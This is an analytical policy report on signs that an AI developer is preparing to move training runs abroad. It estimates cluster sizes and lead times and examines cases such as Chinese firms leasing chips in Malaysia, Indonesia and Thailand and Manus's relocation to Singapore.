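# Early Warning Signs That an AI Developer Is Preparing to Move Training Offshore

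## What moving a training run abroad involves, and how warning time is measured

An AI developer makes a large model through a training run, which is one long computation on thousands of specialised chips. The run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can happen anywhere with enough chips and electricity, including outside the developer's home country. A relocated run is a training run that a developer carries out abroad but would otherwise have carried out at home. The home regulator is the authority in the country the developer is leaving, and the host country is the country that receives the run. A home regulator with rules on training will want to know about a relocation before the run begins, because the finished weights are a file that can easily be copied.

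Most of the documented cases involve Chinese developers. According to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times story, Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China. Those companies went abroad for hardware, and the objections came from the US government rather than their own. There is no confirmed case of a US frontier developer (one of the few companies that train the most capable models) moving training abroad to escape domestic rules. Claims about US companies rest mostly on reasoning about the steps they would have to take.

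### What a run needs

Chips are the hard part of moving a training run abroad. Researchers usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Larger runs may exist, since developers often publish too little for anyone to estimate their size directly.

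An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts of power. To estimate the average draw during training, Epoch AI multiplies that by 2.03 for the switches and other hardware around the chip and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three quarters of the result. This gives about 1.3 kilowatts a chip, or 128 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the whole of Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that its inputs come largely from vague public statements by xAI.

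A developer can send data and code abroad over a network, although the law may prohibit exporting some of the data. Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, The Irish Times reports, so a model customised on a local client's data has to stay in China. Engineers have to prepare the run, monitor it and restart it when something fails. On a rented cluster, they can do most of this from their home country while the provider's staff maintain the machines. The developer, or a company it sets up in the host country, has to sign the contracts and pay.

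Published figures for "training compute" cover only the final run and leave out the many smaller experiments before it, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. Epoch AI estimates that those experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A developer could therefore keep its researchers, its experiments and most of its chips at home and send only the final, largest run abroad, which is a much smaller undertaking than moving the company.

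### Which cluster sizes matter

Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run keeps it usefully busy 40% of the time. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a run the size of Grok 4's needs 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is about 145 days. Spread over 2,400 chips, the size of the cluster in a documented Malaysian case, it is more than 16 years. (Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 4 is 246 million H100-hours, which would take 100,000 chips about 100 days. The two answers are close enough for this purpose.)

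A developer would not wait 16 years, or even two, for a run to finish, because algorithms and chips improve so quickly that it would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. With that limit rounded to nine months, a run like Grok 4's would need a cluster of at least about 54,000 H100s. The same arithmetic gives the largest run that a given cluster could finish in nine months. The comparisons in the table use the training compute estimates that Epoch AI has compiled for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

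| H100s | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | Largest run in nine months (operations) | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 53 years | 7 × 10²⁴ | smaller than Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10²⁵) |
| 2,400 | 16.5 years | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) |
| 5,000 | 8 years | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵) |
| 54,000 | 9 months | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 9.3 × 10²⁶ | nearly twice Grok 4 |

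The table includes the first row because US rules use it. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that since 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has enforced a rule on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies from China and other restricted places. Before the rule took effect, UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* relayed TechCrunch's report of a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of chip power), or about 750 H100s, which is less than one seventieth of the 54,000.

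One good reason to set a threshold so far below the frontier is that the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient annually, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. A cluster that can match GPT-4's computing budget today would therefore produce a considerably better model.

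Developers can also split a run across sites. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart describe a 100,000-chip run divided among 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each. They don't know what the split would cost, but suppose 30% more than a single site. A state evading a treaty would willingly pay that, but a company with competitors might not. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

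Pre-training, the longest phase of training, gives a model its basic abilities. Post-training refines how it performs particular tasks, and can take very little computing. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model that used about 250,000 chip-hours in all, of which post-training took 4,000, or 1.6%. Post-training can also take much more. For another small model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning, which is also post-training, compared with roughly 25,000 for the main phase. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as the test models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters.

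If a final stage took 1.6% of the chip-hours of a run like Grok 4's, 2,400 H100s would finish it in about 96 days, but at 28% they would need more than four and a half years. The measured shares all come from models far smaller than those at the frontier, and extrapolating from them is guesswork. Still, the low end shows that even a small foreign contract may not be harmless, because a developer could pre-train at home and take the weights abroad for the stage that gives the model the abilities its regulator worries about.

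### Three routes abroad

The quickest route is leased compute: chips that another company owns and runs and that the developer rents, usually over a network. The steps, in order:

1. Find a provider with enough free chips and agree a price and a term.
2. Decide which company will sign, register a new one if necessary, and pass the provider's checks on its customers.
3. Sign and pay.
4. Copy the data and code to the cluster.
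5. Run short tests, then start.

The developer can handle registration and clean and pack the data during the negotiations. Only the last two steps have to wait for access. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at roughly zero for rentals below $30 million, and notes that Google Cloud takes some reservations as little as six hours to three days ahead. At about $2 per chip-hour, renting 2,400 H100s for nine months would cost around $31 million, so a cluster of that size is about the limit of what a developer can get almost immediately.

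Frontier-sized leases are a different matter, because few providers have 50,000 idle chips. The customer signs for capacity that the provider still has to install, and the schedule becomes that of the second route, building a data centre:

1. Secure land, money, electricity and a grid connection.
2. Obtain permits.
3. Clear the ground and put up the building.
4. Fit cooling, power equipment, racks and networks.
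5. Install the chips and switch them on, often hall by hall.
6. Copy the data and code, test, and start.

Many of these steps can overlap. The developer can order chips during construction (Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year) and can apply for permits before it has the money. Construction steps are harder to reorder, since the roof must be finished before the fit-out, and the fit-out before the first power. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes 150 days from finished roof to first operation. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years in total, though xAI built its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days, and Meta's much larger Hyperion is scheduled to take four to five years. Nearly all of this experience comes from the United States, and the waits may be shorter abroad. Brookings' *The national security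 implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) mentions countries that offer fast permits, abundant energy and subsidies, although it also credits the United States with one of the fastest times to power in the world.

The third route is to ship chips that the developer already owns:

1. Rent or build a hall abroad with enough power and cooling.
2. Apply for an export licence where the law requires one.
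3. Shut the chips down, remove them and pack them.
4. Ship them and clear customs.
5. Reinstall, reconnect and test them, copy over the data and code, and start.

The company can prepare the hall while it seeks the licence, and transfer the data while the chips are in transit. Steps three to five can overlap only if the company ships the chips in batches, and it can't use chips while they are in transit. Epoch AI's table of delays doesn't cover shipping existing chips abroad. Ownership and export law also limit which companies can take this route. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips but face a legal obstacle. Moving controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if nobody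 sells anything, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out, and the president can tighten those controls without Congress.

### How to measure warning time

A warning sign is an observable event that is more likely if a developer is preparing to move a training run abroad than if it is not. How useful the sign is to a regulator depends on four quantities.

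Lead time is the time from the moment the sign could first be seen to the first training step of the relocated run. (Epoch AI uses the phrase for something longer, from the planning of a model to its release.) Detection delay is the time from that same first moment until the regulator sees the sign and understands it. Response time runs from that understanding to an order that takes effect. What remains is the usable warning:

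usable warning = lead time − detection delay − response time

In a hypothetical case, a developer's foreign lease appears in a public register 60 days before training starts. The regulator's staff find the entry and work out what it means 35 days after it appears. Drafting, approving and serving an order takes another 30 days, so the order takes effect on day 65, five days after training starts. Usable warning is therefore 60 − 35 − 30 = −5 days.

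How much five days matters depends on the length of the run. Five days into a 145-day run, the developer has done about 3% of the computation and the weights aren't worth much yet. If the relocated run is a brief final stage of training on weights that were already good, five days may be most of it. Short runs are also the ones that fit on small rented clusters, where the lead time is shortest.

Lead time is also shorter when steps overlap. A regulator that adds up the typical duration of every step will overestimate the time it has, because a hurried developer does several at once, and the total then depends only on the longest sequence of steps that must be done in order. A developer that already rents a foreign cluster for another purpose can skip these steps and start the training run there.

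### Capacity and intent

A lease, a building or a shipment of chips is evidence that a developer has the capacity to train abroad. Evidence that it intends to do so includes a board paper, an instruction to staff, and the cancellation of a cluster at home just as one of the same size appears elsewhere. Regulators are much more likely to see evidence of capacity, which is weak on its own because AI companies are adding capacity everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

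Developers have ordinary reasons to put some of their growth abroad. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, benefits from being near the users. Brookings notes that training does not, so it can be done wherever power is cheap and permits are quick. Local opposition to data centres in the US is another reason to build abroad. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, published after the US midterm elections of November 2026, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned American data centres. It also reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, spoke of looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks". The article is regional business journalism and relies on comments from company executives. One of them, the head of a Hungarian AI technology recycling firm, calls the trend diversification rather than an exodus. A regulator would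 nearly always be wrong to treat a new foreign site as a sign of flight.

Even a signed contract does not settle what the chips will be used for. The Chinese developer Moonshot was in talks to lease at least 8,000 chips in Europe, chiefly for inference, but had also asked about training, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

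Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks a company could not hide a move beyond the reach of the US government. It would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and moving hundreds or thousands of staff and millions of chips would be front-page news. That seems right for a whole company, but it is less convincing for a single training run. A run on 100,000 H100s would need only about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and if the developer leased a cluster abroad, few employees would need to relocate. The US could still enforce its laws through the developer's headquarters and bank accounts, but the regulator would first have to know about the run.

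Each kind of evidence on whether a developer is training abroad has different limits. Company registers and stock-market filings are reliable about what they contain, but a filing can describe a large contract and omit what the chips will be used for. Trade and licensing records cover only declared shipments. Press reports offer the most direct evidence of how chips are used, but they rely on very few people. The account of Alibaba and ByteDance training in Southeast Asia comes from two unnamed sources, and neither company answered the reporters' questions.

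Satellite images and building permits are harder to fake, but public coverage is incomplete. Epoch AI's survey, the broadest public one, covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. When Epoch AI can't locate a site from imagery alone, it searches for documents such as permits, but this works best on projects nobody is trying to hide. Satellite images also don't reveal when a new tenant moves into an existing building, because the roof looks the same.

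Network logs would show training data leaving for a foreign cluster, but they belong to the developer and its providers, so a regulator needs legal access or a cooperative company to read them. Insiders know the most about intent. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective checks on a wide range of claims about AI development, and point to strong precedent in other fields. But insiders can report a plan only once they know about it, and on the leasing route the developer may need to tell very few people before the run starts.

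## Chinese developers that trained on rented chips abroad

The Wall Street Journal story *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a training run on leased chips abroad. In early March 2025, four engineers from an unnamed Chinese developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They loaded the data from the drives onto about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips that the developer had rented at a Malaysian data centre, and planned to train a model there and bring it home. Public accounts of the cases involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot give fewer dates, though some of those cases involve many more chips.

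### The hard drives flown to Malaysia

Huang and Lin give enough dates to reconstruct most of the sequence. The start of the data work is inferred from the flight date and how long the work took.

| Date | What happened | What an outsider could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The developer turned to the same data centre, through a Singaporean subsidiary | The subsidiary's entry in a company register |
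| Late 2024 | The data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead | Nothing |
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur | A register entry with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent |
| By early January 2025 | Engineers in China began more than eight weeks of work on the data and the training program | Nothing |
| Early March 2025 | Four engineers flew to Malaysia with the drives | Four suitcases at customs |
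| By early June 2025 | The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights | Very little, since the results would fit on one drive |
| 12 June 2025 | The Journal published its story | The story |
| 18 June 2025 | Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the reports | The ministry's statement |

The register entry was the only lasting public trace before the flight, but nobody could have connected its three Malaysian directors and offshore holding company with a Chinese AI developer without already knowing what to look for. Customs officers could have opened the luggage, but the engineers had divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid attracting attention, after carrying them all in one on a trip the year before. The data centre's operator knew about the tenant and the servers, but it had suggested the Malaysian company itself, because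 Nvidia and its vendors had begun auditing the end users of their chips more strictly and both sides thought a local company might draw less scrutiny.

The trade ministry responded within a week of publication but had little to enforce. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story, reports that the ministry was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions. The following month, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for advanced US chips. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the requirement was meant to stop people from moving the chips out of the country, so it would not have affected a tenant who used them in Malaysia.

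Accounts of the case disagree about how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin write that each suitcase held 15 drives and that "the drives contained 80 terabytes". This most naturally means 80 terabytes across all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took it to mean 80 terabytes per drive and arrived at a total of 4.8 petabytes. That can't be right, because the largest hard drives on sale in 2025 held less than 40 terabytes. The mistake makes the transfer look 60 times as large as it was, and so overstates how easy it would have been to detect if the data had been sent over a network.

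The run was small by frontier standards. If each server held the usual eight chips, the cluster had about 2,400. Training cannot have lasted longer than the 14 weeks or so between the flight and the story. If the chips were H100s running at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the run used at most about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 40% of GPT-4's training compute.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in South-East Asia

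The two people who told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training in South-East Asia said the practice had increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. The Irish Times carried their account seven months later, in November. Chinese companies typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners. The leases complied with US export controls because President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have stopped them.

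DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, kept its training in China. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans and was working with Huawei on domestic ones. An outsider who knew in April roughly how many Nvidia chips each company had could have made a decent guess at which of them would seek to train abroad, but the guess would have been about motive. The Financial Times account gives no date, site or chip count for any particular run, so it can't be used to calculate a lead time.

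Specialists already knew about the leasing. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, and that much of the data-centre capacity being built in Malaysia was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Financial Times' sources added that Alibaba and ByteDance were using capacity in the region to train their latest models.

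ByteDance has rented servers with H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The Wall Street Journal reported this in March 2026, 13 months after the lease began. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* summarises the Journal's findings, which also included a plan for about 36,000 B200 chips. The B200 is from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100, and does more than twice as much arithmetic. The planned cluster would therefore have more computing power than the 54,000 H100s needed to finish a training run like Grok 4's in nine months.

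That plan was much easier to notice than the original lease because the hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, and Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth. Aolani had reportedly secured the first payments, though it was not clear who was funding the expansion. In November 2026, eight months after the Journal's report, the project still depended on outside finance. Banks had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for it because of the new US rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. A regulator watching Aolani would have had months to ask what the cluster was for, although the answer might not have helped. The Decoder gives the purpose as research and development outside China and service to ByteDance's customers worldwide. That is believable whether or not ByteDance also meant to train its main models there, because the company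 earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

ByteDance also leases chips in Europe. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a lease in Norway from Nscale, a British provider. The lease came to light through Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing. The Financial Times later put Nscale's leases to Chinese customers at about $3 billion, including 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent, according to *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The summary is from a news site that tags the item as a rumour, so the figures need confirmation.

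### Moonshot in Thailand, Europe and Indonesia

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prioritizes foreign providers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations whom Reuters interviewed for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times). If this is accurate, Moonshot has more reason than most developers to train abroad, but where it trained its best-known model is still disputed.

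Moonshot unveiled that model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026. Five days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips, also of the Blackwell generation, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story on AsiaOne, adds that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called his comments "entirely unfounded". In this case an official spoke before the press did, but after the model was out.

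A year earlier, Kratsios had played down the risk that Chinese developers would use foreign data centres for large training runs, calling such runs "actually pretty easy to flag" (Combs 2025, *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*). The Moonshot episode neither supports nor refutes that claim, because his post shows only that the US government knew about the Thai servers by 22 July. It may have known for months before then.

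The Information, a technology news outlet, reported a different account of K3's training. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, The Information's sources said that Moonshot used two Chinese companies with Blackwell chips in their own data centres. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across sites. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* says that three people confirmed the use of Blackwell chips, which supports Kratsios's claim about the hardware but not his claim about Thailand. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the work. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* says that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers. A regulator looking for one large lease would miss a developer that combined capacity this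 way, since each provider might see only an unremarkable customer.

Moonshot's search for more chips was much more visible than its use of them. Around the time of K3's release, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions so that it could serve existing users, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. The pause was a public sign that it was short of computing power. By late July, The Information was reporting that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4. In early November, CNBC reported that the company had approached European data centres.

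Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) has the fullest account of CNBC's evidence. One of the four sources said Moonshot was also interested in training clusters, and none said that a deal had closed. According to one source, the talks continued after Kratsios's accusation. Moonshot was dealing with neoclouds, companies that buy Nvidia chips to rent them out. Under the proposed terms, it would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. The neoclouds and their lenders wanted protection in case the US later banned such deals.

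Moonshot signed a $150 million contract in Indonesia for a cluster of B300 chips and agreed to pay about half upfront, compared with the usual 15% or so, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The cluster was due to start operating in 2027 at the earliest. Most signs of a relocation look like ordinary growth, but a prepayment this large suggests that the provider thinks the arrangement may soon become illegal. It could also mean that the customer is young and desperate for chips. Only the companies involved and their lenders would normally see the prepayment.

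### Delays after the November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), and the rule took effect on 19 November. The Information reported that day that Moonshot had withdrawn from the Indonesian contract. This is the clearest example in these cases of a government action stopping a foreign lease before the chips came into use, although it is unclear from the available accounts whether Moonshot wanted them for training.

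Reports of delayed models followed within days. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person with knowledge of its operations said that the interval could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its foreign computing power, and estimated that K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027. Chips available in China could not replace that computing power.

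These are not measured effects of the rule. GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, according to one of The Business Times' sources. Moonshot had the same problem. The rule had also not yet forced a complete cut-off, because foreign data centres that already served Chinese customers could apply to continue and had until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin interviewed for Voice of America, expected the distillation measures to slow updates to existing models first, and the limits on remote computing to affect mainly the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

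The delays do suggest how much some developers depend on foreign clusters. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than other Chinese developers, which also train on domestic hardware. A regulator can also use a developer's regular releases to estimate when it will need computing power. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would have released K4 around January 2027, so it would have needed most of the computing power for the model in the autumn of 2026. That autumn, CNBC reported that one source had described Moonshot as "very aggressive" in looking for chips.

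### How long it takes to lease existing chips

The timing is very different when the provider has to buy the chips first, as a case from Jakarta shows. The Wall Street Journal's November 2025 article *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traces about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian data centre, where INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had contracted to use them. The server maker and Indosat, the Indonesian telecom company that bought the chips, began negotiating in mid-2024. Indosat bought the servers only after it had secured INF as a customer. Workers were still installing them in October 2025, about 15 months after the talks began.

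The table compares the dates on which developers began using foreign chips with the dates on which the public learned about it.

| Case | Use of the chips began | First public report | Timing of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia, earlier use | July 2024 | June 2025 | 11 months after |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia, hard drives | March 2025 | June 2025 | 14 weeks after |
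| ByteDance, Malaysia, H100 lease | February 2025 | March 2026 | 13 months after |
| Moonshot, Thailand | unknown, before 22 July 2026 | 22 July 2026 | after, by an unknown margin |
| INF Tech, Indonesia, new chips | after installation in late 2025 | November 2025 | at about the same time |
| Moonshot, Indonesia, cancelled | planned for 2027 at the earliest | November 2026 | at least six weeks before |

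Press reports came months late in all three Malaysian cases. They came sooner in Indonesia, where INF's chips were new and Moonshot's were not yet in service. Six cases are far too few for statistics, but there is good reason to expect reporters to learn about new chips sooner than about leases of installed ones. Someone has to finance, order, ship and install new chips, and each step involves people who may talk to a reporter, whereas a lease of installed chips needs little more than a contract.

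The earliest sign of the March 2025 training run in Malaysia that an outsider could have spotted was probably the registration of the Kuala Lumpur company. If the "late 2024" request to register it came in October and the developer complied immediately, the entry appeared about five months before the flight. If the developer waited until the last moment, it appeared only days before. A reasonable central estimate for a developer that needs a new local company is two to three months, assuming a request in November or December and a few weeks of paperwork. Training began sometime after the flight, so the lead time before training may be slightly longer.

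A developer returning to the same servers would give much less warning. Its Malaysian company would already exist, so it could rent them again without leaving any new trace visible to outsiders until its engineers packed their suitcases. A developer can also take over someone else's lease. Huang and Lin mention a Beijing technology company that took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. Together with Epoch AI's estimate that small rentals involve almost no delay, these examples suggest a lead time of days to about three months for a few thousand existing chips. For chips that a provider has to order, the Jakarta case suggests more than a year, though it started with private negotiations that few outsiders could have seen.

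The uncertain registration date makes little difference to the usable warning, because lead time and detection delay are both measured from the moment the sign appears, and the date cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Usable warning is therefore the time from the day the regulator understood what was happening to the start of training, minus the response time. For an authority that learned about the Malaysian run from the newspaper, that was about minus 14 weeks, before subtracting any time to draft an order. By then the engineers were back in China with the weights. An earlier registration would have helped only a regulator that was already checking the register and could recognise the entry.

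### Why these cases may mislead

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, so their lead times are probably longer than usual. Reporters have more chances to hear about a deal that takes months and involves brokers, lenders and a new company than about a quick renewal with a provider that says nothing. The lead time for a typical lease of existing chips may therefore be closer to days than to three months, though nobody knows how many such leases there are.

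The dates of the press reports are also weak evidence about how quickly regulators can detect a training run. Journalists were the first to disclose every case except the Thai one, but most of the leasing was legal, and governments rarely announce lawful activity. The Journal found no evidence that the Jakarta deals broke US law, and Nvidia said that its staff had cleared partners such as Aolani before supplying them. US officials may have known about several of these arrangements and had no reason to object publicly.

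More importantly for a home regulator, these developers were getting around American rules rather than Chinese ones. When reporters asked about the Malaysian case, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing required Chinese companies to follow local laws, and criticised countries that pressed others to restrict cooperation with China. The developer had to avoid attention from Nvidia's auditors and Malaysian customs, but it had no obvious reason to hide the project from its own government.

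If a developer were escaping its home country's rules, the regulator there could inspect its offices and question its staff. In the Malaysian case, the longest known stage of preparation was the eight weeks of data work in China. The US government had no practical way to see that work, but a home regulator with inspection powers might have found it two months before the flight. Knowing this, the developer would probably disguise the work as preparation for a domestic run, which would look much the same in its early stages.

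## Foreign subsidiaries and staff transfers

The Chinese government had little reason to object when developers rented chips in Malaysia, but it did object to the sale of Manus, a start-up that moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Although the case involved moving a company rather than a large training run, nearly every step has a public date, from the registration of the Singapore company to the government's final order, so one can measure how long a home state took to respond.

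### Manus's move to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. Its Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from 2 August 2023, according to companieshouse.sg's *BUTTERFLY EFFECT PTE. LTD*, a commercial listing of register data. That was 19 months before Manus launched its agent and 23 months before the press reported that it was leaving China.

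The agent was an immediate success. In April 2025 the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million. Marina Yue Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, writes that by the middle of the year a Cayman Islands holding company and the Singapore company had replaced the old Beijing-centred structure. She dates the headquarters move to June, while Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, says Manus announced it in July.

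The staff cuts became public on 8 July. TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* reported that more than 40 core technical employees had moved and that layoffs had begun in China. That night Manus told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently, according to TechNode (2025). City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025) reported that by 11 July the company had apparently cleared its accounts on the Chinese platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu, and that a former employee said a planned partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team was off.

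Zhang writes that Manus had 120 employees, transferred 40 and laid off the rest. TMTPost's wording could also mean that 120 people remained in China after the 40 left. Either way, the company moved its technical core by relocating only 40 people.

Manus had several reasons to leave China. US rules bar most American investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly investigating Benchmark's stake. Gordon says a Singaporean company might also find it easier to get Nvidia chips. KrASIA cites reports that Manus mainly wanted less exposure to tightening regulation in China. If those reports are right, Manus is a rare case of an AI company moving partly to escape its own government's rules.

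### How long Beijing took to act

Meta announced the purchase of about $2 billion on 29 December 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce announced a review on 8 January 2026, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the deal on 27 April. Both government dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of government decisions on technology. The table shows the number of days from each public sign to the review announcement and to the prohibition.

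| Public sign | Date | Days to the review | Days to the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore company registered | 2 August 2023 | 890 | 999 |
| Singapore company applies for the US trademark "Manus" | 31 March 2025 | 283 | 392 |
| UK trade mark journal names the Singapore company | 20 June 2025 | 202 | 311 |
| Press reports the staff transfer and layoffs | 8 July 2025 | 184 | 293 |
| Meta announces the purchase | 29 December 2025 | 10 | 119 |

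Officials probably knew about the move throughout the six months between the press reports and the review, since The Paper belongs to a state-owned media group in Shanghai. They seem to have tolerated it until an American company bought Manus. Yet the ministry's review covered the transfer of staff and technology to Singapore as well as the sale, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China Reviews Meta’s $2bn Acquisition of AI Platform Manus* (Zhang and Xing, 2026). If Chinese law gave the ministry grounds to question the transfer in January, it probably did in July too.

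If the engineers had started a training run the size of Grok 4's in Singapore on 8 July, using 100,000 H100s, it would have taken about 145 days and finished at the end of November, before Meta had announced anything. Even an 8.6-month run, the longest Epoch AI thinks is worth doing, would have ended a month before the prohibition.

The government restricted the founders before it stopped the deal. In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, asked about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. The two men could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026). Both were living in Singapore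 by then, so the ban worked only because they had gone to Beijing when summoned.

Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, explains why a state can still put pressure on a company that has left. The founders may have family in the country, the company may have operations there, and any acquirer may want to keep selling there or buying from local suppliers. American regulators would have far more of this leverage over a large American developer that sent only one training run abroad.

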